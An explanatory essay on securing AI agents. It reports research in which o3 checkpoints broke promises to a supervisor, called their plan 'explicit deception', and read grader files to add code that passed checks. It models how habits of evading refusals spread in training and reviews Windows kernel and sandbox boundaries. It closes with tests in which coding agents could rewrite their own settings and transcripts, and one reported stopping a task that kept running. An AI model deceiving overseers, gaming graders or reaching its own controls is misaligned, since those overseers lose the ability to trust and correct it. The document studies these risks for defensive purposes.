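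A reward-seeking model and one that does what its developers want behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues changed what the model believed. They trained two copies of it on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy learned that the grader favoured a certain behaviour while the developer's leadership favoured the opposite, and the other copy learned the reverse. They then compared how often each copy showed the behaviour:

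gap = R(grader for, leadership against) − R(grader against, leadership for)

R is the rate of the behaviour in each copy. A positive gap means that the model sided with the grader.

The researchers first tried this on three versions of an open model, each trained to please a known party: the grader, the users or the leadership. The method usually identified the right party, but the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four evaluations.

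They then applied it to checkpoints, or saved stages, of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor that it will not use a certain file-editing tool, and then must either keep the promise or break it to complete the job. The percentages show how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
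|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint also broke its promise close to 87% of the time before it had learned anything from the invented documents. In one transcript the researchers chose, it reasoned that the grader would run tests that only a finished task could pass, decided to make the promise and break it, and described its plan as "explicit deception".

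The promise was the only barrier to the model using the tool, so the experiment tested a rule that the policy may choose to follow, like one in an agent's standing instructions. If the harness had removed the tool, the model could not have used it at either stage of training, whatever it believed about the grader.

In the same training run, some o3 checkpoints searched for the program that would grade them and read it, in up to a third of samples on the tests for reward-seeking. In one transcript, the model found a grading file in its sandbox and added irrelevant code because the file checked for it. This would have been much harder if that control had been outside the agent's reach, with the grader stored outside the sandbox.

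Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend in harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 evaluations, the model sided with the grader more strongly as training went on, while its preferences among users, leadership and an invented European law changed comparatively little. The trend was clear on two of the four main evaluations but weaker and mixed on the other two. The researchers examined other explanations, such as later checkpoints remembering the documents better, and found none that accounted for the results.

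These findings apply to coding tasks and to versions of o3 that had no safety training, so they can't show how often a released agent behaves this way. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the effect with Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after this kind of reinforcement learning, and did not find it. Reinforcement learning evidently doesn't always produce the tendency, and nobody yet knows which differences between o3 and Olmo 3 matter.

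Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more common. Højmark and colleagues suggest that reward-seeking in particular might spread because working out what the grader wants scores well in many training environments, while a trick that fools one particular test is useless elsewhere. They therefore expect further training to make models rely more on reward-seeking.

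*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies an equation from evolutionary biology, the Price equation. In a simplified form, it is

Δz = Cov(w, z) / w̄

Here z measures how strongly an attempt shows the trait, and Δz is the change in the average z. The weight w is how much training counts an attempt, and w̄ is the average weight. The covariance Cov(w, z) is positive when attempts that show more of the trait tend to get more weight.

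Suppose that after a refusal an agent looks for another route in 20% of its attempts. These attempts earn the reward 80% of the time, and the others earn it 50% of the time. On average, attempts earn the reward 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 56% of the time, and those that look for another route contribute 0.2 × 0.8 = 16 of those 56 percentage points. If training weights attempts by their reward, the agent then looks for another route in 16 / 56, or about 28.6%, of its attempts. If the success rates stay the same, the share rises to 39% after a second round of training and 51% after a third. Real training algorithms are more complicated, but the direction of the change is the same.

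The grader in this example rewarded finished tasks, and the habit of evasion spread because it went along with finishing them, though nobody set out to reward it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* demonstrates the effect in a small simulated policy whose rewards depended on the quality of each action. Traits became more common if they tended to accompany good actions and rarer if they tended to accompany poor ones. The equation also implies that this kind of training can't select a trait that never appears in any attempt, because the covariance is then zero.

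Developers can use the same arithmetic to discourage a habit. If a grader penalises attempts that get round a refusal, the covariance becomes negative and the habit declines. A secure sandbox during training may also improve the resulting policy, because looking for a way past boundaries that hold earns no reward.

An agent's habit of trying another route after a failure would be hard to train away completely, because users often want it to do this. When a command fails because a software library is missing, a good coding agent installs the library or finds a substitute. It may learn to treat a permission error differently, but it receives both kinds of failure as text and learns to distinguish them only from examples.

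## How well the Windows kernel boundary has held

An agent that looks for another route after each refusal may eventually try the kernel, because every other limit on the machine depends on it. Defenders of the comparison with Windows treat the kernel as out of the agent's reach, while sceptics point to the flaws that Microsoft fixes in it every month. Windows NT has been in use since 1993, so there is a long record to check.

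### What Microsoft undertakes

Microsoft first published its criteria for fixing Windows flaws in September 2018. Their goal for the kernel boundary is that a user-mode process without administrator rights cannot read or alter the kernel's code or data. When someone reports a flaw, Microsoft asks whether it defeats the purpose of a named boundary or security feature, and whether it is severe enough. If both answers are yes, Microsoft intends to issue an update or guidance for supported versions "where commercially reasonable". Otherwise, by default, Microsoft leaves the flaw for a later version of Windows.

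Microsoft promises to fix flaws in the boundary but doesn't guarantee that nobody will get through it. A machine that misses its updates keeps the old flaws, which anyone can now look up.

Some Windows barriers provide less protection than they appear to. Windows loads its kernel at an address that attackers can't easily predict, but Microsoft does not promise to fix ways of discovering that address. Windows Server containers share the host's kernel and are not meant to separate parties that may attack each other. Microsoft recommends running each container in its own virtual machine for that purpose, and an agent that might attack its surroundings belongs in a container of this type.

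An agent's vendor could publish a similar list. If a harness asks Alice for approval before it runs a command, she can't tell from using it whether the vendor would treat a way to bypass this approval step as an urgent flaw or a known limitation.

### Graphics code in ring 0

In 1996 Windows NT 4.0 moved most of its graphics code out of a user-mode process and into a kernel-mode driver called win32k.sys. Microsoft argued that reliability would hardly suffer, because NT could not keep running without its graphics process anyway. That was a fair point about crashes, but it did not address attacks. An attacker who exploited a flaw in the graphics code could now gain ring 0 access instead of control of a user-mode process.

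The driver is large, and almost every program with a window calls it, so attackers have a lot to probe. In April 2011 Microsoft fixed thirty flaws in it in a single bulletin, MS11-034. Later that year researchers found that spyware called Duqu had entered computers through a Word document with a malicious font. Windows interpreted fonts in kernel mode, so a mistake in the font code exposed the whole system to the document's author.

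Microsoft has since reversed part of the move. Since 2016 Windows 10 has interpreted fonts in a restricted user-mode process, and a program can give up its access to win32k.sys, as parts of the Chrome browser do. But thirty years after the move, most of the driver is still in ring 0. Cisco Talos' *Microsoft Patch Tuesday for September 2026* (2026) names at least seven Win32k flaws among those that Microsoft thought attackers were more likely to exploit.

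In an agent system, the closest parallel is complicated code that the harness runs inside its own process for speed or convenience, such as a PDF reader or a tool that turns web pages into text. Many of the files it handles come from strangers. If the PDF reader has a flaw, an attacker could use a malicious document to take over the process that holds the agent's keys and permission rules. Running the reader in a separate process with no keys, like the one Windows now uses for fonts, would confine the damage.

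### Other companies' drivers

Hardware makers write many of the drivers that Windows loads into ring 0, and for a long time bugs in those drivers were the main reason Windows crashed. *Improving the Reliability of Commodity Operating Systems* (Swift, Bershad and Levy, 2003) reported that drivers caused 85% of recent failures in Windows XP.

Microsoft's main control over drivers is the digital signature. Since Windows Vista, 64-bit versions have by default refused to load a kernel driver without one, and since 2016 new drivers have generally needed a signature from Microsoft itself. A signature shows where a driver came from and that nobody has altered it since, but a signed driver can still have flaws, and its signature usually stays valid after someone finds one. Attackers with administrator rights have therefore installed old, properly signed drivers and exploited the flaws in them. Microsoft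 maintains a list of drivers for Windows to block, but it can add a bad driver only after learning about it.

Some flawed drivers came with Windows itself. According to TecnetOne's *Microsoft Patch Tuesday January 2026* (2026), Microsoft removed two Agere modem drivers that month because of a flaw with a 2023 CVE number. Microsoft had kept shipping the drivers with Windows even though few people still used the modems.

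Third-party tool servers, programs that give an agent extra tools such as access to a calendar or a company database, are comparable to drivers in Windows. If the harness loads one into its own process, or starts it with the harness's token and keys, the server becomes part of the agent's trusted computing base, and its flaws matter as much as the harness's own. A badge confirming who published the server has the same limits as a driver's signature. Removing servers that nobody uses is an easier precaution, as the modem drivers suggest.

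### The CrowdStrike outage

Makers of security software have had strong reasons to put part of their products in ring 0, where a product can observe every program, start before most malware, and resist removal. CrowdStrike's Falcon is one such product.

On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike sent Falcon's users a new file of detection rules. According to the company's root cause analysis, the rules called for 21 pieces of input, but the code that used them supplied only 20. When Falcon tried to read the missing one, it read memory outside the list. This caused an error in kernel mode, and Windows stopped the machine. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but Falcon's driver loads early in startup, so many computers crashed again whenever they restarted, and technicians had to repair them by hand. Microsoft estimated that the fault had affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of the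 total, but these included machines that airlines and hospitals depended on.

There was no attack, and no program had crossed from ring 3 to ring 0 without permission. Microsoft had certified and signed the driver, but the driver's rules were data, which CrowdStrike could change at any time without a new signature. The certificate was therefore poor evidence of what the driver would do after the rules changed.

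Microsoft has since worked to move such products out of the kernel. In June 2025 it announced a platform for security companies to build products that run in user mode, with a private preview for selected partners from July. It could not simply bar its competitors from the kernel, because in 2009 it had promised the European Commission that it would give other security companies the same interfaces its own products use. But a user-mode product can observe only what the kernel exposes to it, and it relies on the kernel to keep malware from shutting it down.

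An agent's monitor is in a similar position to Falcon. If a company sends a faulty rules file to all its agents' monitors at once and they crash, every agent either stops work or runs unwatched, depending on whether the harness is set to halt when its monitor fails. Halting is probably the better choice for an agent that can make payments. Sending the file to a few machines first would limit the damage either way, and CrowdStrike adopted staged releases after the outage.

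### Meltdown

In all these cases the processor's check worked as designed, and the trouble came from code already in ring 0. But Meltdown, which researchers made public on 3 January 2018, was a fault in the processor. Lipp, Schwarz and colleagues showed in *Meltdown* (2018) that a user-mode program could read the kernel's memory on many Intel processors then in use, at up to about 500 kilobytes a second.

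Processors save time by starting later instructions before earlier ones have finished, and they discard any work they should not have done. On the affected chips, a forbidden read could pass real data to the instructions after it before the processor raised an exception and discarded the results. But the discarded work left traces in the cache, a small fast memory inside the chip, and a program could infer the data from those traces.

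A program could not use Meltdown to change the kernel's records and so grant itself a permission, but it could read passwords and keys that happened to be in memory. Microsoft's goal for the kernel boundary covers reading as well as writing, so the boundary failed on affected machines.

The researchers thought that nearly every Intel processor since 1995 might be affected, and they confirmed the fault on chips from as early as 2011. Anderson's warning about tiger teams applies here, since years without a known break-in had not shown that the hardware's check was sound.

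Microsoft had to work around the hardware flaw in software. On affected processors, Windows now keeps two sets of page tables for a process. The set it uses in ring 3 leaves out almost all of the kernel, so there is nothing to read at the omitted addresses. Switching between the sets makes every system call somewhat slower.

Microsoft's first fix was worse than the original flaw for some customers. Its January and February 2018 updates for 64-bit Windows 7 and Windows Server 2008 R2 set one bit wrongly, the user/supervisor flag on an entry that controlled access to the page tables. The processor enforced the faulty table as written, so any program could read and write all of memory. The researcher Ulf Frisk found the error, and Microsoft corrected it in March.

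A harness could repeat Meltdown's basic mistake if it started a tool call while the monitor was still deciding whether to allow it, then discarded the result if the monitor refused. The agent would never receive the result, but the call might already have contacted an outside server or altered a file. Even a refusal can leak information if its wording shows whether a secret file exists.

### A level above the kernel

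By 2015 Microsoft no longer relied on the NT kernel to guard everything on the machine. Windows 10 introduced virtualization-based security (VBS), which uses a hypervisor to protect some memory from the kernel. A hypervisor is software that runs beneath an operating system and can divide one machine among several operating systems.

The hypervisor has its own address-translation tables, which the NT kernel can't change. The processor checks each memory access against both these tables and the kernel's. If the hypervisor has blocked the NT kernel from reading a page, even code in ring 0 cannot read it, much as a user-mode program cannot read a supervisor page.

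Windows uses this to create two virtual trust levels (VTLs), each with its own ring 0 and ring 3:

| | Ring 3 | Ring 0 |
|---|---|---|
| VTL 1, more trusted | A few protected programs, such as the one that guards logon secrets | The Secure Kernel |
| VTL 0, less trusted | Ordinary programs and most Windows services | The NT kernel and drivers |

The Secure Kernel is far smaller than the NT kernel and does not load hardware makers' drivers. One feature, Credential Guard, keeps logon secrets in VTL 1, so an attacker who takes over a driver still can't read them from memory. Another, memory integrity, prevents the NT kernel from making a page of its own memory executable until the Secure Kernel has checked the signature of the code on it.

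On 24 October 2024 Microsoft added the Secure Kernel to the kernel boundary in its servicing criteria and created a separate boundary around programs that VBS protects. The exception for administrators applies only to the NT kernel, which implies that Microsoft means to keep even administrators out of the Secure Kernel. It has never promised that for the NT kernel.

Two privilege levels have been enough to separate applications from the operating system. The problem was the amount of code that had come to share ring 0, and Intel's spare rings would have done little against a hostile driver. VBS puts a small, security-critical part of the system out of reach of the rest, which is too large for anyone to check fully. That brings Windows closer to Anderson's third criterion, although Microsoft has not proved the Secure Kernel or the hypervisor correct.

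Virtualization-based security (VBS) has had flaws too. Zero Day Initiative's *The January 2026 Security Update Review* (2026) describes one that let attackers reach the highest virtual trust level, and its author could not recall an earlier fix of that kind within VBS. According to Cisco Talos, Microsoft fixed four critical flaws in the Secure Kernel in September 2026, as well as others in Credential Guard and in Hyper-V, its hypervisor. Microsoft rated exploitation of the four Secure Kernel flaws as less likely.

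Microsoft acknowledged that someone with administrator rights could also replace updated system files with earlier versions, reintroducing weaknesses in VBS that the company had already fixed. It responded by revoking the outdated files.

An agent's harness, with its tools, file readers and settings, is the part that is large and can't be checked. An operator could keep the agent's keys outside it, in a small service on another virtual machine that signs approved requests and never releases a key. A hijacked harness could still request signatures it shouldn't get, so the service would need its own rules about what to sign. The operator would also have to prevent anyone from reinstalling an old version of the service.

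### Flaws found with AI in 2026

Most of this record dates from a time when people searched for the flaws. Microsoft fixed 120 flaws in May 2026, 570 in July and 974 in September, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Shatters Patch Tuesday Record With 974 CVE Fixes in September 2026* (2026). In July, Microsoft had warned customers to expect a surge in fixes because its own AI agents were looking for flaws.

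In October, Microsoft fixed 1,413 vulnerabilities, as Kovacs (2026) reported in *Microsoft Patches Record 1,413 Vulnerabilities, Including Exploited Windows Zero-Day*. That one release contained more fixes than all of 2020, the previous record year, when Microsoft fixed 1,261. Krebs (2026) writes in *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* that Microsoft credits large language models for the volume. The Windows figures below come from two 2026 articles by Huculak, *Microsoft just broke its October Patch Tuesday record again* and, for November, *Microsoft's November 2026 security update fixes 726 vulnerabilities on Windows*.

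| 2026 | All Microsoft products | Windows | Windows share |
|---|---|---|---|
| September | 974 | 723 | 74% |
| October | 1,413 | 1,102 | 78% |
| November | 1,094 | 726 | 66% |

The number of kernel flaws is smaller than the Windows total, which also includes flaws in programs such as Paint and Media Player. Tenable's *Microsoft's March 2026 Patch Tuesday Addresses 83 CVEs* (2026) counted six flaws in the Windows Kernel component that let a user gain privileges from January to March, before the surge. For September alone, Cisco Talos lists at least four such flaws, plus two that disclose information, and its list covers only flaws rated important that Microsoft thought attackers were more likely to exploit. The monthly number of kernel flaws has therefore probably increased, but the two counts were made too differently to show by how much.

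Any total of kernel flaws also depends on which components it includes. Microsoft labels each flaw with a component, and "Windows Kernel" is only one of the labels for code that runs in ring 0. Win32k and many drivers have their own. *Microsoft Patch Tuesday, July 2026* (2026), a table of that month's flaws by component, has a separate row for "Windows Kernel-Mode Driver" with three entries. A count of the ways an agent might have got into ring 0 would have to include all of these.

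Individual flaws are more informative than the totals. A review on the website of CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident centre, describes a Windows Kernel flaw from June 2026 with a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. It let attackers elsewhere on a network run code with the system's highest privileges without logging in, without any action by the user, and without first having a program running in user mode.

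A flaw that attackers were already exploiting when Microsoft fixed it in September bears more directly on agents. It was in ALPC, the mechanism Windows processes use to send each other messages. Fortra's *September 2026 Patch Tuesday Analysis* (2026) explains that a program confined to an AppContainer, a Windows sandbox, could use the flaw to escape and gain the rights of SYSTEM, the most powerful local account. Microsoft lists AppContainer as a boundary. CrowdStrike's *September 2026 Patch Tuesday* (2026) adds that common malware and more targeted attackers have long used flaws of this class as the last step from user mode to kernel mode.

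Until the update arrived, an agent in an AppContainer could in principle have escaped through the same flaw. Stricter rules about files or websites would not have prevented this, because the flaw was in the underlying code those rules depend on.

### Faster discovery and faster repair

Most of the flaws were presumably there already, so more fixes do not mean that Windows has become worse. Each fix leaves one fewer flaw for an attacker to find. Microsoft also has an advantage over attackers, since it has the source code and can prepare a fix before announcing a flaw.

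Across software in general, the number of flaws that attackers exploit seems to have roughly doubled in a year, even though the share they exploit has held steady. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck recorded 100,222 newly published flaws in 2026 by 13 November. Another tracker, CVE.ICU, counted 48,150 in all of 2025. VulnCheck puts the share that attackers exploit at a steady 1.4% or so, which would be about 1,400 of the 2026 flaws and about 670 of the 2025 flaws. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) cites Google data showing that the number of exploitations has grown by almost 100%.

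Microsoft's products have fared better so far. Krebs reported in mid-October that Microsoft had fixed more than 4,000 flaws in 2026, while only 26 Microsoft flaws had entered the US government's catalogue of known exploited flaws that year. Tenable's *Microsoft Patch Tuesday 2025 Year in Review* counted 24 exploited flaws for 2025. The two lists use different rules, but there is no sign in them that attacks on Microsoft's software have grown as fast as the fixes. In July a VulnCheck researcher took a similar view of AI-found flaws generally, which was that AI was for now helping people find flaws more than exploit them (Poireault, 2026, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*).

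Of the 24 exploited flaws in Tenable's 2025 figures, 62.5% let attackers raise their privileges. This is a concern because attackers use such flaws once they have a program running on the machine, and an agent that runs commands is already in that position.

Publishing a fix can also help attackers target computers that don't have it yet, because anyone can compare the old code with the new and work out what was wrong. Microsoft (2026) acknowledged in May that AI lets people study patches faster. Companies often test updates before installing them, in case they break other software, and Krebs notes that the huge releases put extra strain on the people who do this.

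Suppose attackers have a probability q of turning a newly published flaw into a working attack before a company installs the update. If the flaws are independent, the chance that attackers succeed with at least one of n flaws is 1 − (1 − q)^n, the same formula as for an agent's repeated attempts against a monitor. If q is 0.1%, the chance is about 11% for May's 120 flaws and about 76% for October's 1,413.

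That value of q is invented. The true value may have fallen as n rose, because AI searches may find many flaws that are hard to exploit. The small number of Microsoft flaws in the government's catalogue suggests this. The company can't change n, but it can lower q by installing the update sooner. Windows updates are cumulative, so it can install October's Windows fixes together.

Operators of agents can often install updates faster than other companies. A virtual machine that exists only to run an agent seldom contains old accounting software that an update might break, and the operator can replace it after each task with a fresh, fully updated one. Replacing it also removes anything the last task left behind. The virtual machine also adds a second boundary, because an agent that breaks into the kernel inside it still has to get past the hypervisor.

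A promptly updated Windows kernel is a strong barrier to an agent with no particular skill at finding flaws. Such an agent is much more likely to do harm with the permissions it already has. The record supports less confidence about an agent as good at finding flaws as the systems behind the October release. Most past attackers were people, who needed weeks or months to find a new way into ring 0 and usually had to get a program onto the machine first. A capable agent would already be running on the machine and could look for flaws while it did its assigned work.

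## Where deployed agents keep their controls

A sound kernel protects an agent's permission file only if someone has put the file behind a boundary the kernel enforces. Vendors call their agents sandboxed, but Alice cannot tell from that word alone whether an agent's commands can open its settings, keys and logs. That depends on the product, the mode it runs in and, in one case, whether the user clicked "Yes" in an administrator prompt.

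### Three Windows tools that did not fit

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, runs its harness on the programmer's computer and its model in the cloud. In September 2025 the Windows version had no sandbox, according to Wiesen's *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*. Users either approved nearly every command, including those that only read a file, or let the agent run everything unchecked.

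OpenAI wanted something in between. A command could read almost any file the user could, but write only in the workspace, the folder where the user had started Codex. It would have no internet access unless the user allowed it. The same limits would apply to every process the command started. macOS and Linux come with tools for this, and Windows has three that looked promising.

AppContainer, the native Windows sandbox, gives an app only the resources it declares. It suits apps whose needs are known in advance. But Codex runs shells, Git, Python and whatever else the model picks, so nobody can list the resources it will need beforehand.

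Windows Sandbox is a disposable virtual machine with a fresh desktop that can run almost any program behind a much stronger barrier. But a programmer wants the agent to work on the real project with the tools already installed, and both would be outside the virtual machine. Home editions of Windows also don't include Windows Sandbox.

The third tool was integrity levels. Windows labels processes and files as low, medium or high, and a process can't write to anything with a higher label than its own, even if the access control list would allow it. OpenAI could have run Codex at the low level and relabelled the workspace to match, but then every other low-integrity process on the machine could also have written to the programmer's source code.

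Only the last of these objections was about security. OpenAI rejected the virtual machine, the strongest barrier of the three, because it would have made the agent less useful.

### Two checks on every write

OpenAI used a write-restricted token, a variant of the access token that carries a second list of identities. Reading works as usual. Windows allows a write only if it passes two checks, first against the user and then against the second list.

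Windows identifies each user, group and logon session by a security identifier, or SID. A SID doesn't have to belong to anyone, so OpenAI created one called sandbox-write and gave it permission to write in the workspace. OpenAI also denied it write access to three folders there: .git, which holds the project's version history, and .codex and .agents, which hold files that steer coding agents. The second list in the token contains sandbox-write, the current logon session and Everyone, a built-in group.

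Suppose Alice starts Codex in her project folder and the agent's commands try to write in four places.

| Place | Is Alice allowed? | Is anyone on the second list allowed? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project folder | Yes | Yes, sandbox-write | Windows allows the write |
| The project's .codex folder | Yes | No, its access list denies sandbox-write | Windows blocks it |
| Alice's letters | Yes | No | Windows blocks it |
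| A folder open to Everyone | Yes | Yes, Everyone | Windows allows the write |

An agent's settings need the protection in the second row. The access check has the same result whether the model tries to edit the file on its own or is prompted to by a hostile web page.

The last row shows a gap in the sandbox. OpenAI's *Windows*, the documentation for Codex on that system, warns that the sandbox can't fully protect folders that the Everyone group can write to, and advises users to tighten those permissions. The sandbox therefore depends on the access lists already on the machine, some of which an installer may have set carelessly.

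### From advisory limits to separate accounts

The first version of OpenAI's sandbox needed no administrator rights. This was convenient for users but ruled out Windows Firewall, which generally needs them. Instead, OpenAI changed the settings that programs read before going online, so that common tools such as Git would try to connect to a dead address and fail.

Wiesen calls this protection "advisory". A program can bypass it by ignoring those settings and opening its own connection, as many harmless programs do. Windows applied the sandbox's write control to every write, but the network limit worked only if the program used the settings. The network limit therefore failed Anderson's criteria, because the check was not always invoked.

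Even with administrator rights, the first design could not use the firewall to block the agent's commands without also blocking Alice. A firewall rule can apply to a user, but the commands ran as Alice, so the rule would have blocked her too. A rule can also apply to a program, but blocking codex.exe would not block the Python process it started, and blocking Python would also block Alice's own scripts. Windows can't match a rule to the invented SID in the token's second list, so the commands needed their own user account.

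In the current design, a setup program asks once for administrator approval and then does four things:

- It creates two local accounts, CodexSandboxOffline and CodexSandboxOnline.
- It adds firewall rules that block all outbound traffic from the offline account.
- It encrypts the passwords of both accounts and stores them where neither account can read them.
- It lets both accounts read many of the folders Alice can read, because one Windows user normally can't open another's profile.

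Commands still get a write-restricted token, but it now belongs to a sandbox account instead of Alice's. Windows would not reliably let codex.exe, running as Alice, start a process with the sandbox account's restricted token, so codex.exe starts a small program, the command runner, under the sandbox account. The runner then makes the restricted token and starts the command.

| Layer | Whose authority it has | What it does |
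|---|---|---|
| codex.exe | Alice's | Runs the agent loop and requests commands |
| Setup program | An administrator's, during setup | Creates the accounts, access rules and firewall rules |
| Command runner | A sandbox account's | Makes the restricted token and starts the command |
| The command | A sandbox account's, with restricted writing | Carries out the tool call |

All four layers run in ring 3, even the setup program, which has administrator rights. The NT kernel, rather than any of these layers, checks each write and connection as it happens, using the accounts, access lists and firewall rules that OpenAI's software has set up. The design is a good example of using an actual kernel to govern an agent, and it needed no new code in ring 0.

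The second account also puts a firmer boundary around the commands. Microsoft's servicing criteria list the separation between users as a security boundary, but they do not list restricted tokens. A command that escaped its restricted token would still run as the sandbox user, not as Alice.

The harness, however, keeps all of Alice's authority. Pirch and colleagues had this arrangement in mind when they compared the harness to a kernel, and it puts codex.exe inside the trusted computing base. If a malicious file exploited a flaw in codex.exe itself, the attacker would get Alice's rights and the sandbox accounts would offer no protection.

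The other weak point is that the sandbox is meant to let commands read whatever Alice can read, including any key she keeps in an ordinary file. The firewall stops a command in the offline account from sending the key anywhere directly, but the harness passes the command's output, which may include the key, to the model. OpenAI hid its own sandbox passwords from the sandbox accounts, and Alice could do the same with her keys if none of the agent's commands need them.

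The stronger sandbox also works only if its setup succeeds. According to OpenAI, Codex falls back to the first design if the user declines the administrator prompt or if company policy forbids new accounts or firewall changes. The fallback still limits file writes, but it has no separate account and only the weaker network protection. Companies that lock down their laptops may end up with this weaker sandbox unless their IT department helps with the setup. Codex also has a full access mode, which doesn't limit commands to the project folder.

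### Microsoft's agent accounts and workspace

OpenAI had to build its sandbox from existing parts, but Microsoft can change Windows itself. Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) announced a standard account for agents, separate from the user's. When an agent uses this account to open a file, Windows checks the agent's token, so the user can share one folder with the agent and keep the rest private.

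The same announcement introduced the agent workspace, where an agent has its own desktop and can see little of what the user is doing. Both features were part of an experimental setting that was off by default. Microsoft said the workspace used recognised security boundaries, which the company would defend under its usual servicing criteria. Those criteria list the separations between users and between logon sessions as boundaries, and an agent with its own account and desktop relies on both. The workspace was still in private preview in November 2025.

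Microsoft would therefore have to treat an agent's escape from its workspace into Alice's session as a flaw in Windows, not as a limitation of an AI product.

### Microsoft Execution Containers

In June 2026 Microsoft previewed a more general system, Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC). A developer writes a policy that lists the files and network destinations a program may use, and MXC selects a container to enforce it. The containers differ in strength. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) describes process isolation as fast and light enough for coding agents, and recommends sessions under separate accounts for long jobs that run alongside the user's own work. In such a session, Windows records the agent's activity under the agent's identity, so an investigator can distinguish it from Alice's.

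*Microsoft Execution Containers*, Microsoft's October 2026 announcement of MXC's general availability, states that an agent "cannot be its own security authority". Its example is a coding agent that has to update a website. The agent is allowed to read the production server's configuration to learn how the site works, but not to change it. Without a boundary, the agent might decide that editing the configuration is the quickest way to finish, and break the site. MXC keeps the policy outside the agent's control, so the agent can't give itself permission to edit the configuration.

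Each type of container rests on a different boundary:

| Feature | Boundary beneath it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Agent workspace | Between users and between logon sessions | Private preview in November 2025 |
| MXC process isolation | AppContainer, in the default Windows version | Generally available since October 2026 |
| MXC session isolation | Between users and between logon sessions | Announced in June 2026, at first without an interactive desktop |
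| MXC micro-VMs | Between virtual machines, enforced by the hypervisor | Planned as of June 2026 |

OpenAI had rejected AppContainer for Codex. MXC makes AppContainer easier to use, but someone still has to decide in advance what the agent will need. GitHub has nonetheless adopted MXC process isolation for its Copilot command-line agent, and Wiesen said in June that OpenAI was exploring MXC with Microsoft.

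The label "process container" also covers more than one mechanism. Origin analyzed the preview and found that the process container was the only stable option on Windows, and that it resolved to one of three isolation tiers when it ran. Two computers with the same policy may therefore have different protection.

During the preview, Microsoft advised against relying on its eXecution Container (MXC) for security. *Microsoft eXecution Container (MXC)*, a developer's notes on the project, quotes Microsoft's warning that "no MXC profiles should be treated as security boundaries currently" and that the default policies were too permissive. Microsoft also listed filtering by network host among MXC's features while noting that Windows did not yet support it, so a developer who read only the feature list could have assumed the filtering worked.

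Microsoft removed the warning from the instructions in October, just before general availability. That is weaker than a promise, though, and the firmest commitment behind process isolation still seems to be the one Microsoft makes for AppContainer. Even under that commitment, Microsoft may fix a flaw only after attackers have used it, as happened with the AppContainer escape exploited in September.

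Developers can put different parts of an agent in a container, and the choice determines which controls are out of reach. In the coding example in Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows*, the agent runs in the user's session and its tool calls can run in containers. This protects the harness's settings from the commands, much as Codex does, but leaves the harness with the user's authority. MXC can also contain the whole agent, which removes the harness's excess authority but puts its settings in the container, where commands may be able to change them. The MXC policy stays outside in both cases, so an agent that edited its own settings could gain no more than the policy already allows.

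Companies also want to set the policy themselves instead of leaving it to the user. Millward (2026) reported in *Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy* on 9 October that Microsoft would "soon" let companies manage process containers through Intune, its service for administering company computers. Nair (2026) reported in *MXC Containment Policies To Control AI Agent Permissions And Access* that Microsoft was introducing these policies by 20 November. If the IT department sets the policy, neither Alice nor an agent that has taken over her account should be able to loosen it.

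### Three coding agents in three modes

Vendors' descriptions explain what a design is meant to do, but Li and colleagues used scripted runs to test what the harnesses of Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI actually block. The runs covered three permission modes: the default, one for editing files and one called bypass, in which the user has switched off most checks.

| | Claude Code | Codex CLI | Gemini CLI |
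|---|---|---|---|
| Version tested | 2.1.289 | 0.160.0 | 0.62.0 |
| Main limit on writing outside the workspace | Approval prompt | Kernel sandbox | Check inside the file tool |
| Could a shell command write there in bypass mode? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Modes in which the agent could change its own settings | Bypass | Bypass | Edits and bypass |
| Could it rewrite its transcript in bypass mode? | Yes | Yes | No |
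| Sub-agent's right to write outside the workspace | Same as parent's | Same as parent's | Same as parent's |
| Stopping a background task | Reported success, but the process kept running | Worked | No stop tool |

Of the agents' file tools, only Gemini CLI's still refused to write outside the workspace in bypass mode, but this check was in the tool and did not restrict the shell. In the modes that use Codex CLI's sandbox, the kernel applies it to the process, so it restricts the shell as well.

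The write to Gemini CLI's transcript failed partly by luck. A filter blocked the particular kind of shell command used, but no one had protected the file itself.

Most of the writable controls turned up in bypass mode, where the user had asked for no limits, so it would be unfair to count them as broken boundaries. But Windows handles the same situation better. Even if Alice trusts a program completely, it can't rewrite the Windows security log, because she can't rewrite it herself. The coding agents keep their settings and transcripts in the user's files, so nothing protects those files once the user switches the limits off.

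The result for edits mode is more worrying, because a user who lets Gemini CLI edit files without asking is probably thinking of source code, but the agent's own settings are also stored in a file. Li and colleagues showed that the agent could write to that file, but they did not establish that Gemini CLI would then act on the change.

A sub-agent is a second agent that the first one starts to do part of a job. In all 45 runs, across every combination of product and mode, a sub-agent could write outside the workspace if and only if its parent could. Windows processes also pass their tokens on to the processes they start, and the Codex sandbox relies on this to keep every descendant of a command inside. Inheritance keeps limits in place, but it also passes on privileges that a helper may not need. A program can avoid this by starting the helper with a reduced token, so that one which only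 summarises a web page can't write anywhere. None of the three harnesses reduced a sub-agent's authority in these tests.

A similar problem arose with reports from sub-agents, which the harness labels with the name of the agent that wrote them. When Li and colleagues put a false label in the text of a report, Claude Code rewrote it and Gemini CLI enclosed it so that it could not pass for a real one. In Codex CLI, the false label looked the same as a real one. The researchers did not test whether the false label changed what the parent agent did.

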